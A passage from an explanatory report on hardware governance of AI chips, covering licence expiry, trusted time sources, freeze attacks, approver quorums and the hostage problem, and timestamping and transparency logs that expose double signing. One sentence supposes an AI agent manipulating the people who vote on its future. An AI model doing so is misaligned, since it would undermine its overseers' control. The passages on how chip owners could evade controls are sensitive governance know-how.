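Each renewal can fail, so shorter licences mean more failures. Suppose one renewal in a million fails and halts a chip. With 90-day licences, 20,000 chips need about 80,000 renewals a year, so the owner would see a failure roughly once in 12 years. With daily licences, they would need 7.3 million renewals a year, and about seven would fail. In a training run that links all the chips, one halted chip can hold up the rest.

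Network outages are a bigger worry, so Petrie recommends in the off-switch paper that licences last for days, giving operators time to restore communications. If an owner renewed a seven-day licence every day, it would not expire during a six-day outage. Keeping spare licences in reserve would also protect against outages, but each spare lengthens the delay before new rules take effect. A chip with one weekly licence in use and four in reserve could run for five weeks without adopting version 8. To discourage stockpiling, the 2024 design lets regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its existing licences before they issue more.

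Short-lived licences also use up memory. The firmware design would ideally record each used licence in the chip's electronic fuses, tiny links that the chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last 25 years with quarterly licences but only 100 days with daily ones. Petrie's off-switch avoids the problem with a *nonce*, a random number that a circuit generates for a single use. The circuit accepts only a licence that matches its current nonce, so it needs no record of old licences. But each circuit needs its own licence, so if a million chips had 1,000 circuits each and renewed twice a day, the issuer would have to sign two billion licences daily.

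### Air-gapped sites and one-way links

Some of the most sensitive data centres may be *air-gapped*, with no connection to outside networks. Petrie and Aarne point out that licences and updates can arrive by any channel, so a courier could bring them on a memory stick. For frequent renewals they suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A typical one is an optical fibre with a transmitter outside the site and only a receiver inside, so stolen model weights cannot leave by the route that licences come in. The diode does not protect against harmful files coming in, so the chip must still check every signature.

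Licences that depend on nonces do not suit a data diode, because the nonces must leave the site before the licences can arrive. With Petrie's 16-byte nonces and 1,000 circuits per chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips would send out 320 megabytes of random numbers at every renewal. A thief could hide stolen data in that traffic, since well-encrypted data also looks random.

Petrie's numbered licences are a better fit. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers once and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. Only the check against stockpiling requires further reports from inside. A single licence covering all flexHEG chips, with a minimum version and an expiry date, would be simplest, but it works only if the chips have the right date.

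### Telling the time inside a sealed enclosure

A flexHEG device could get the time in several ways, each with its own weakness:

| Source of time | After a power cut | Behind a data diode | What an owner might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Keeps running | Works | Stop the clock or drain its battery |
| Cycle counter | Loses its count, unless stored securely | Works | Leave the chip idle |
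| Signed time broadcast | Must wait for the next one | Works | Delay or block the signal |
| Roughtime | Must ask again | Fails, because the chip must send a request | Delay or block the reply |

Ordinary inaccuracy in a battery-backed clock is not a serious problem. A typical quartz clock might gain or lose 20 seconds in every million, which is about 10.5 minutes over a year and less than three minutes over a 90-day licence. Heating the clock to delay expiry would not help an owner much either. The crystals used in most small clocks slow down by about 0.034 parts per million times the square of the temperature difference from 25°C. At 85°C, that would give the owner an extra 16 minutes on a 90-day licence.

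An owner who could stop the clock, or replace its ticking with a slower signal, would gain far more. The clock therefore belongs inside the tamper-protected enclosure. Its battery needs to last as long as the chip, because opening the enclosure to replace the battery would destroy the device. As Petrie notes, AI chips probably contain several hardware clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. Corrections from outside also need tight limits, because setting the clock back could revive version 7 and setting it far forward could make every licence expire at once.

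**Cycle counters** need no battery or date, but they measure work rather than time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up their allowance of cycles. The company in B's territory could set aside 20,000 chips with 58 days' worth of cycles and carry out a run of 10^26 operations under version 7 a year after everyone else had switched. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy. When the power goes off, both of Petrie's designs discard any allowance already loaded, which would at least force the company to keep the chips switched on.

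Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast authenticated navigation messages, so a receiver can detect forgeries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers using such signals to establish where a chip is, and notes that owners would probably have to install antennas. The same signals could supply the date. But authentication does not show that a signal is live, and an owner could record it on Monday and play it back on Friday. A genuine signal dated 1 March therefore proves only that the date is 1 March or later, which still lets the chip permanently rule out all earlier dates. A dated licence serves the same purpose. However, an owner who prefers the old rules can disconnect the antenna so that the chip receives no newer signals.

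**Roughtime.** This internet protocol, which Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, specify for devices that may have no idea of the time, solves the replay problem with a nonce. It is not a proposal for AI chips, but a chip could use it as follows:

1. The chip sends a fresh nonce to a time server.
2. The server replies with the time and a margin of error, and signs them together with a value derived from the request.
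3. The chip checks the signature. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, so the reply must be newer than the request.
4. The chip uses its own timer to see how long the exchange took. If the answer was ten seconds, an attacker cannot have delayed the reply by more than that.

Roughtime also helps catch dishonest servers. A chip can ask C's server for the time, build its next nonce from C's reply, and send that nonce to A's server. A's reply must then have been made after C's, so it should give a later time. If C's reply gives 1 March and A's gives 20 February, the signed replies prove to anyone that at least one server is wrong. Ladd and Dansarie leave a separate review process to decide which one is wrong and what to do about it.

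The IESG, the steering group that approves internet standards, has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental specification. Roughtime's signatures use Ed25519, so chips with a long working life would need a quantum-resistant variant.

### Freeze attacks

A *freeze attack* keeps a device on old software by hiding newer releases. The attacker keeps supplying genuine but outdated files, or cuts the connection. The Update Framework counters this with a small timestamp file that identifies the current release. The publisher signs a new timestamp file often, perhaps daily, and each one expires soon afterwards. A device that cannot get a valid one abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack.

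On a laptop, that warning goes to the victim, but the owner of an AI chip may be the attacker and would willingly ignore it. A flexHEG chip therefore has to restrict its own operation when it stops receiving fresh information, which The Update Framework does not require of ordinary computers.

Expiry dates also fail on a device that has the wrong date. Cars contain dozens of small computers, many without a dependable clock, and an old file can look current to a computer whose clock is a year behind. Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for vehicles, requires each computer to establish the time before it checks an update. In one method, every computer in the car sends a random number to a time server, the server signs the list of numbers together with the time, and each computer checks that its own number is in the list. A data centre could use the same method to give 20,000 chips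 the time with one signature.

Uptane's computers also send back signed reports of what they have installed and the latest time they have verified. This lets the manufacturer notice a car that has stopped receiving updates. Adding the latest verified time to a chip's attestation would expose frozen clusters in the same way, but not chips that the owner keeps hidden.

Neither system fully covers a case that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which a few approvers secretly extend the lifetime of version 7 for their own data centres. The chips there receive a genuine signature and a new expiry date, and cannot detect that version 8 exists.

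### After a power cut

After an ordinary power cut, a chip with a working battery-backed clock can check whether its ruleset and licence have expired, and carry on if they haven't. Recovery is harder if the clock has also stopped. The chip could resume from the time last saved in its secure memory, but every outage would then give the owner extra time. If the chip saved the time once a day, the owner could keep it on the same date indefinitely by cutting power to the chip and its clock every 23 hours. The chip can therefore safely use the saved time only to rule out earlier dates.

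Petrie's off-switch is the strictest design. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so the chip does nothing until a fresh licence arrives. This defeats the trick with the power supply, but if an outage took down both power and network, the data centre would sit idle until somebody restored communications. Licences that last for days would not help, because the chips would lose them when the power failed.

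A less disruptive option is for a chip without trusted time to run only the baseline ruleset, so that small workloads could continue while it requests the date. Where an expiry is predictable, the chip could also warn the owner early enough to save a partly trained model.

If A ran the only time server, it could keep E's chips restricted after any power cut by not replying. If all five approvers ran servers, and a chip accepted the time once any three replies agreed to within a minute, no two approvers could prevent a restart or impose a false date. At an air-gapped site, the request and the replies would still have to travel by some channel other than the data diode, probably with a courier.

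## Who should hold the signing keys, and what happens when they disagree?

If version 7 of the rules expires on 1 March, anyone who can block version 8 can threaten to stop every chip that runs version 7. The choice of approvers therefore matters as much as the cryptography, but technical studies tend not to address it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers the technical mechanisms but not the institutions behind an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. It found no prototype and lists the choice of signatories among the open questions. The most detailed discussion is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's volume on international security.

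### The basic configuration

Aarne and Petrie start with a simple arrangement in which every approver must sign a rule change and each update expires after a set period. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, some fraction of them can extend the current one. Aarne and Petrie assume a small group of approvers, all major states or blocs with real negotiating leverage.

The five approvers in the example work slightly differently, because any four can pass version 8. In general, if an update needs k of n signatures, a group can block it when fewer than k approvers remain outside the group. That takes n − k + 1 members. For five approvers:

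| Signatures required | Approvers who can pass a rule | Approvers who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

States could also hold different numbers of votes. Suppose A and B have three votes each, C, D and E have one each, and a rule needs seven of the nine. Three votes are then enough to block it, so A or B can block alone, while C, D and E can block only together. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a position like A's, so they concentrate on the case where every approver has a veto.

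The signers could be people instead of governments. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a module that enforces signed rules on AI systems. Any M of N authorised individuals could approve a rule, much as a parliamentary majority does. That comparison assumes the signers can vote as they like. A state could split its votes among several independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

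### Unanimity or a supermajority

Under unanimity, the other approvers can't pass a ruleset that slows down E's chips unless E signs it. With a quorum of four, they can pass it without E, and E needs at least one ally to stop them. But a quorum of four would also let the others bind A if A were far ahead in AI and refused every limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this arrangement if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted.

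A high quorum also makes bad rules harder to repeal. Suppose A to D throttle E's chips, and C and D later change their minds. Repeal needs four signatures, so A and B can prevent it. With a quorum of three, C, D and E could repeal the rule. Expiry gives E some leverage, because A and B can't renew the throttle alone if extending a ruleset takes more than two signatures.

The quorum also determines whose risk tolerance prevails. Suppose the lowest caps that A, B, C, D and E would accept are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 × 10^25 operations. Under unanimity, the cap stays at 10^26 because E will accept nothing lower. With a quorum of four, A, B, C and D can lower it to 5 × 10^25, as in version 8, and with a quorum of three, A, B and C could lower it to 3 × 10^25. Aarne and Petrie conclude that, under unanimity, the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of risk for everyone, and that a larger group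 will usually include someone even more tolerant.

That conclusion holds for new restrictions as long as the old rules stay in force while the approvers disagree. When a proposal would relax a rule, the most cautious approver has the veto. If the rules expire unless replaced, that approver can force a complete halt by blocking a replacement.

Larger groups and higher quorums also make agreement slower. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of supporting a given rule, a group of five would approve it unanimously 59% of the time, and a group of ten 35% of the time. At least four of the five would support it 92% of the time.

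Blockchain projects sometimes have to intervene while a theft is under way, which provides some evidence on how quickly signers can act. *Legitimate Overrides* reports that the median time to contain the damage was about 30 minutes where a small set of signers could act. Delegated bodies, such as security councils, took about 90 minutes, and on-chain votes took days. Governments would probably be slower than any small group of blockchain signers, since their signers would need political approval. Even 30 minutes is three times the interval between updates that Dalrymple has in mind for emergencies.

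Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of change need different numbers of signatures, so the approvers could use a lower quorum for urgent measures. For example, three approvers could impose a lower cap that lapses after a week unless a fourth signs. This would make an emergency response faster, but would also let three approvers interrupt everyone's work for a week.

### The hostage problem

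Suppose every update needs all five signatures, version 7 expires on 1 March, and nobody can extend it. In February, E announces that it will sign version 8 only if A shares some of its chip technology. If A refuses, every flexHEG chip locks down, including E's own. An approver with 2,000 chips can bear that more easily than one with 200,000, so the approver with the least at stake may have the strongest bargaining position. Aarne and Petrie warn that such threats could extract excessive concessions and make the system unstable.

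The threat is worse if E has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

With a quorum of four out of five, E would need a partner to carry out its threat, but two approvers could still withhold approval until the other three met their demands.

Chips could not safely treat an approver's silence as consent after a deadline. E's objection would have to reach each chip, and an owner who wanted version 8 could block the message. Petrie and colleagues make the same point about remote off-switches. Because the owner controls what information reaches the device, an order to stop is unreliable, and only a permission that expires will work. A chip also cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle unresponsive signatories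 as an unsolved problem.

### Letting fewer approvers extend the old rules

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to make extending the current ruleset easier than replacing it. In the simplest version, any one approver can extend it. E could still block version 8, but A could keep version 7 running for everybody, and a shutdown would require all five to refuse to extend it.

This works less well when updates pass by supermajority. Suppose A to D sign version 8 over E's objection. E could then extend version 7, and owners in its territory could keep the old cap. An extension must require more signatures than the losing side has if the update is to bind that side. A quorum of four leaves at most one approver on the losing side, so an extension must require at least two signatures. Under unanimity nobody is outvoted, but an approver could still sign version 8 and secretly extend version 7, unless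 others can detect the double signing.

Raising the number of signatures for an extension makes this kind of evasion harder and a shutdown easier. The table assumes that an update needs four of five signatures and, as before, that each key has a 5% chance of being lost:

| Signatures needed to extend version 7 | Approvers who can force a shutdown | Chance that lost keys force one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
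| 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% |

Three signatures strike a balance, since three approvers would have to collude either to keep the old cap in force or to shut everything down. Smaller groups have less room for compromise. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers and extension by majority, any two have leverage over the third. They add that some people might welcome this, because a group could use its leverage to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or greater safety.

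Extensions do not help when the current ruleset is the problem. Suppose E finds a flaw in version 7 that lets its chips ignore the cap. If signing must be unanimous, E can refuse to sign a corrected version. The others can extend version 7, but they would remain bound by a cap that E has escaped. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make binding rulesets unacceptable to many key states. With a quorum of four, A to D could fix the flaw or, if E's chips were already beyond control, release their own chips from the cap.

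### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A shutdown would be less of a threat if expired chips reverted to a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues compare a baseline to a bill of rights and suggest it could permit two kinds of computing. The first is any computation on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and has limited bandwidth to the outside. The second is specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while the approvers argued about the next training cap. If the authorities approved most popular models, most of the chips that serve users might never need an operating licence.

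Aarne and Petrie think a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary. It could also make a supermajority more acceptable, because an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline. They still doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research.

The level is difficult to set because too high a limit lets owners carry on with most of what the rules were meant to prevent, while too low a limit protects almost nothing. The form of the limit matters too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND licensing scheme that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. An owner of 200,000 chips that normally sustain 10^15 operations a second could still train a model to version 8's cap in about 290 days. A limit of 256 chips per cluster would stretch the same run to more than six years, however many chips the owner had.

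But a limit on cluster size works only if separate clusters cannot be combined to train one model. The same survey reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An owner who found a way to join 78 baseline clusters, about 20,000 chips in all, could reach the cap in 29 days.

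The approvers could not force a correction onto those chips. If they could rewrite the baseline, they could also remove it, and it would no longer protect anyone from them. So nobody can patch flaws in any irrevocable baseline without the users' cooperation, which Petrie and Aarne regard as a major drawback. Some users would install a patch voluntarily, but those exploiting the flaw would have a strong reason to refuse.

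Permanently approved workloads carry a similar risk, because a model's potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release. Petrie and colleagues add that states able to approve workloads alone might undermine the international rules, so these approvals would also need several signatures. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early flexHEG chips, though later ones might include it.

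### Accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately leaving the hostage problem in place. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only while every major stakeholder consents, which would make E's power to stop it a safeguard. This would be easier to accept if research chips were separate from those that run finished models. A veto would then halt new research, but hospitals and businesses could keep running finished models under a baseline that prohibits research and development.

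The argument is strongest if approvers refuse because they are worried about the risks. But E may want money or technology instead, and the signing process can't show which. A veto also means that losing any one key would stop research, a 22.6% risk on the same assumptions as before. And an approver that had already escaped the rules could veto everyone else's research without limiting its own.

For five approvers who distrust one another, requiring four signatures for updates and three for extensions looks like the best compromise. No single approver could then block a rule, force a shutdown or extend an old cap. Major powers may still reject this arrangement because each of them could be outvoted.

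### Promises about future rules

Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain policies, so that states have less to fear from being outvoted. According to the April 2025 reports, early chips probably could not support this.

Even a simple promise is hard to enforce. Suppose the approvers want to guarantee that the training cap will never fall below 10^25 operations. A permanent layer of firmware could easily read the cap in each new ruleset and reject anything lower. But four approvers could leave the stated cap unchanged and sign new firmware that counts every operation twice, which would halve the real cap. To prevent this, the permanent layer would also have to fix how chips count operations, and the more it fixes, the less the rules can adapt to new kinds of chips and training. A promise not to disadvantage particular states is harder still to enforce, because nobody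 knows how to define it precisely enough for a chip to check.

Dalrymple is more optimistic about the software. He cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that programmers can produce software with no exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce. Such proofs could show that the permanent layer meets its specification, but the approvers would still have to agree on that specification, including what counts as unfair treatment of a state.

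A *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive, is easier to build, because voluntary updates already have that effect. It also removes the worry that a later update will make chips report to an authority. But the approvers cannot add new kinds of control, tighten the rules when they discover a new danger, or force owners to install security fixes.

A ratchet therefore makes most sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments the risks are real but leaves their extent unclear. New chips might then block all workloads above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions over time. These chips might go first to data centres that run approved models, and research might move to them later.

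Even a strict limit would weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a permanent allowance of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today. Aarne and Petrie note that older chips without flexHEG protections would cause the same problem anyway.

Rivals could also make promises without sharing any power to write rules. Under the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe, A could lock its own chips to a cap for a year if B did the same. Each would promise to renew well before the year ended, so the other would have some warning if it didn't. They could take turns committing part of their chips to avoid trusting each other all at once. Petrie and colleagues think that chips limited to verification, and perhaps such commitments, would come closest to the privacy that Dalrymple originally wanted. Since nobody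 could force an update on an owner, it would matter much less who held the signing keys. But neither side could tighten the other's rules in an emergency.

### Smaller states, companies and the public

A system with a handful of approvers leaves most countries without a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one by acting as a bloc. If E were a bloc of 20 states whose signature needed the consent of 11, it would take 10 members to withhold the signature. The bloc would still have only one of the five signatures, and the other four approvers could outvote it.

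Holding a signing key also gives a state less influence if it cannot leave the system. A state that makes its own AI chips could gradually leave by producing chips without guarantee processors, while a state that imports them would have to accept the chips others sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that puts some countries in a "Compute South", less able to shape how AI develops, and others in a "Compute Desert", with little prospect of using compute governance to influence AI.

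*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that countries and companies might adopt governed chips because development banks could help pay for them in public health systems, farming advice services and schools, and because chipmakers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. Subsidies would spread the chips to poorer countries without giving those countries a say in the rules.

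According to Aarne and Petrie, some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate their own vote. If such a company were based in A's territory, A might be able to compel it to sign, effectively giving A a second vote. A leading AI developer with a vote could also favour rules that hold back its competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that established AI companies could capture centralised controls and use them to suppress academic and open-source research.

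The approvers need not be states or companies. Chandra and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI agent decide its future. Supporters and objectors each contribute from an allotted currency, and for each side the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 units scores only 36, despite spending more than all the supporters combined. An agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, much as an update might need more signatures than an extension.

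The scheme suits cases like an agent that a town uses for its own services. Chandra and colleagues exclude cases of catastrophic or irreversible harm, where a separately certified safety limit must override the vote. They also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it. Rules for the largest training runs would therefore need another authority.

### Who can switch off whose chips

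*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote shutdown as political, because whoever controls it gains leverage over other countries, and many of them will refuse to accept that. The survey contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their nuclear facilities remotely. Splitting the power among several governments could help, but the survey found no detailed design for doing so.

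The danger is greatest with licences for individual chips. A general ruleset would normally apply to everyone, including the states that wrote it, but a licensing authority can single out one owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could need a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one of five signatures is enough, a chip stops only when all five governments refuse to sign, but if all five are required, any one government can stop it. Accepting any one signature protects owners best, but it also lets a government keep a favoured company's chips running after the company has broken the rules.

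Aarne and Petrie also propose applying enforcement only to specialised AI chips, never to personal devices. Participating states would restrict the system to genuine threats to international security, perhaps in their constitutions. Nothing in the chip would enforce this restriction, so the approvers could later broaden the rules. Chips that only report are safer in this respect, because they keep working even if their owner refuses a request for verification. A government could still punish the refusal by ordinary means.

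Supporters of flexHEG also argue that governments will build something like it only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In that case, they say, governments will impose some form of control anyway, and shared keys would be better than control by one state. This is a good argument for requiring a quorum rather than a licence that A alone can issue. It is a weaker argument for putting the switches into chips beforehand, since a government could take over the hardware without ever agreeing to share the keys.

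This could become a practical problem because of the order in which governments get keys. Dalrymple envisages that the system might begin under a single government and become multilateral later by updating the quorum, without new hardware. If A were that government, it would have to sign the update that gives B, C, D and E their keys. Until it did, it could change the rules on every chip by itself.

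## How can everyone prove when a rule was issued and that all received the same one?

Even if five governments share the signing keys, one of them can still sign two conflicting rulesets. Suppose A joins B, C and D in signing version 8, which halves the training cap, and then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for its own hidden data centres. Everyone else would have to obey the new cap, while A's hidden data centres kept the old one. Aarne and Petrie describe this cheat as a risk of letting only a few approvers extend a ruleset, though doing so is otherwise a useful safeguard against a forced shutdown.

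### How many approvers must sign twice

Suppose k₁ of n approvers sign an update and k₂ of them sign a conflicting extension. If nobody signed both, the signatures would come from k₁ + k₂ different approvers. When that is more than n, some approvers must have signed twice, and there must be at least

k₁ + k₂ − n

of them. Designers of distributed databases use the same count to stop two halves of a system from making contradictory decisions. For the five approvers in the example it gives:

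| Conflicting records | Calculation | Fewest approvers who signed both |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival version 8s | 4 + 4 − 5 | 3 |
| Version 8 and a three-signature extension of version 7 | 4 + 3 − 5 | 2 |
| Version 8 and a two-signature extension | 4 + 2 − 5 | 1 |
| Version 8 and a one-signature extension | 4 + 1 − 5 | 0 |

E did not sign version 8, so it can sign an extension without double signing. A and E would still need one more signer for a three-signature extension.

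The formula counts keys, so a thief with two approvers' keys could produce the overlapping signatures without any government cheating. It also assumes the list of approvers stays the same. If F replaced E between the two signings, six approvers would have held keys, and two updates with four signatures each might share only two signers.

The overlap exposes no one until somebody compares the two records, and A and its partners would have a strong incentive to keep the extension inside their own data centres. The approvers' signatures must also be separate, because a joint threshold signature would not show who took part.

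Even a comparison might not show who cheated. If the talks are going badly in January, A, B and C might openly extend version 7 to the end of March as a precaution. If the talks then succeed and all three sign version 8 with effect from 1 March, they will have double signed in good faith. The same extension signed in late February would look like cheating. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the signatures alone, because a signer can write any date into a record.

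### Dating a document

Inventors used to date their ideas in laboratory notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, which are hard to alter without leaving traces. Haber and Stornetta looked for a digital equivalent in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The simplest solution is a service that receives a document's hash, adds the time and signs both. The document stays private, but a dishonest service could sign a false date.

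Their solution was to link the certificates. Each one contains a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash, and data from the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's own links. If A wanted to backdate an extension from March to January, the service would have to insert a new certificate between two it had already issued, and the later one's links would no longer match the certificate before it. The service also couldn't issue a certificate dated next month, because it would have to include data from requests that nobody has made yet.

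The one remaining attack is to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Publishing the latest hash widely makes this much harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) recounts that the company Surety has used this method since 1995 and was still printing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018. A forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

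Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service. The document's hash determines a random selection of a fixed number of clients, each of whom must sign the hash with the current time. To get a false date, a forger would have to keep changing the document until the selection contained only accomplices. If half of all clients were dishonest and each document needed 40 signatures, this would take about a trillion (2^40) attempts. Five approvers are far too few to draw from, but universities, companies and standards bodies in all five territories could form a large enough pool.

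Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a signature remains good evidence after somebody breaks the signature scheme, provided a trustworthy timestamp shows that the signature existed before the break. The approvers could therefore timestamp version 8 and its signatures again every few years, each time with the strongest method available. Each new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate, because renewing the certificate alone, as the 1991 paper suggested, fails if the weakness lies in the hash function.

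Many timestamping services now follow *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which went back to relying on a trusted authority. The authority signs a token containing the document's hash, the time and a unique serial number, without seeing the document itself. The format doesn't include links to earlier tokens, so a client has to trust the authority's clock and honesty.

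Rivals could avoid this by collecting tokens from three authorities, each run by a different approver. If no more than two approvers lie, at least one token's date is genuine, so the document must have existed by the latest of the three dates. Clock errors hardly matter at this scale. Tokens can state a margin of error, and if two tokens' times differ by more than their combined margins, they show which document came first.

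### Bracketing the signature

A timestamp shows that a document existed by the stated date but, as Haber and Stornetta acknowledge, the document could be much older. A could exploit this by collecting signatures on an extension in January, when nobody objects to it, and withholding the signed extension until version 8 comes into force.

According to Bayer and colleagues, an author who wants to show that a document was created after a given moment must include something nobody could have predicted before then, as a hostage might hold up that day's newspaper in a photograph. To show that it was created before a given moment, the author must use the document to cause an event that others can observe.

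A *randomness beacon* supplies the unpredictable part. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a public service that publishes 512 fresh random bits at regular intervals, for example once a minute. Each of these pulses carries a number, a time and a signature, and includes a hash that links it to earlier pulses. (Some beacons also support encryption that opens on a set date.) An entry in a public log can supply the observable event. The approvers could combine the two as follows:

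1. At noon on 1 February, they add the latest pulse to the record for version 8.
2. Each approver checks the pulse and signs the whole record, including the pulse.
3. They submit the record and all the signatures to a public log.
4. Independent parties confirm at 12:40 that the log contains the entry.

All the signatures must then have been made between 12:00 and 12:40. The log entry has to cover the signatures as well as the record, because otherwise an approver could add a signature later.

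A signer can choose an old pulse, but that only widens the bracket between the pulse and the log entry. If chips rejected any record with a bracket longer than a week, A's extension from January would be useless by March.

The beacon's operator could still cheat. If A ran the only beacon and had worked out March's pulses in January, it could make a January signature look like a March one. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to limit this: operators can insert outside values that nobody could have known earlier. A pulse that depends on such a value can't have been computed before the value was known. The paper also proposes that several countries run compatible beacons. The approvers could then require pulses from any three of five beacons, and the proof would hold unless three operators colluded.

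Having several beacons also protects against breakdowns. *PQC Evidence Records* (Alhemeiri, 2026), an unfinished proposal for preserving signed data, pairs beacon pulses with log entries in much the same way. It reports that on 5 September 2026, live pulses from NIST's beacon named a new certificate but carried signatures that matched neither the new key nor the old one. Software that follows the proposal would reject such pulses. If NIST's beacon had been the only one, the approvers could not have signed an update until NIST fixed the fault.

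Alhemeiri adds that NIST signs its pulses with RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. A forger could then invent pulses with any date, so anyone who wants to check a record decades later should keep a copy of the published chain. Checking the links between distant pulses takes little work, because in the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe, fewer than 200 pulses are enough to connect two that are 50 years apart.

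A newer American beacon, CURBy, gives outsiders more to check. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder launched it in 2025, and it derives its random numbers from measurements on entangled photons. In its first 40 days it produced a result in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Its protocol lets several organisations link their hash chains, so that if one of them manipulates the results, the others can detect it.

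### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Transparency logs come from web security. A browser trusts a website if a recognised authority has signed the site's certificate, so a careless or corrupt authority can help somebody impersonate a bank. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs of these certificates, so that the bank can notice one it never asked for. They point out that the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

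Suppose a log contains the records for versions 1 to 8 of the ruleset. The operator arranges them in a *Merkle tree*:

1. Hash each record, to get h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash these values in pairs. Joining h₇ and h₈, for example, gives h₇₈.
3. Join the pairs in the same way to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈.
4. Join those two to get a single value, the *root*, and sign it together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a *checkpoint*.

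Changing one character in any record would change the root. To prove that version 8 is in the log, the operator supplies an *inclusion proof*, which consists here of h₇, h₅₆ and h₁₋₄. A chip hashes its own copy of the record to get h₈, joins it with h₇, joins the result with h₅₆, and joins that result with h₁₋₄. If this produces the signed root, the record is in the log.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with about a million entries (2^20), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

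A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose E saved the checkpoint when the log had seven entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends E h₁₋₄, h₅₆, h₇ and h₈. E rebuilds the old root from the first three hashes and the new root from all four. If both match the roots in the checkpoints, nobody has altered or removed the first seven entries. For a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

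Logging helps against secret extensions only if the chips require proof of it. Sigsum, a project that builds general-purpose signature logs, aims to make every use of a signer's key visible. *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, explains that the signature comes with a proof of logging and that the user stores a policy on whom to trust alongside the signer's public key. If AI chips worked this way, A would have to publish its extension or its own chips would reject it.

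Publishing the extension still doesn't stop it from working. Laurie and colleagues say that logs let people detect bad certificates but do not prevent authorities from issuing them. If somebody was watching the log, B, C, D and E would see A's extension soon after it appeared and would then have to respond politically.

A log of rulesets would be small enough for a chip to receive every entry and rebuild the root itself, which would prevent its owner from leaving anything out. Four updates and 52 weekly licences would add 56 entries a year, or 1.3 megabytes with about 24 kilobytes of quantum-resistant signatures per entry. At that rate, the log would take almost 19,000 years to reach about a million entries. Even at Dalrymple's ten-minute intervals, it would take 20 years. If the chip found version 8 in the log, it could refuse to extend version 7 past version 8's start date. It could not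 detect version 8 from an inclusion proof for the extension alone.

### Two logs under one name

The operator of a log could keep two trees, showing A's chips one that contains the secret extension and everyone else one that does not. Both would pass every inclusion and consistency test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a *split view* defeats their auditing methods, and leave the solution to other work.

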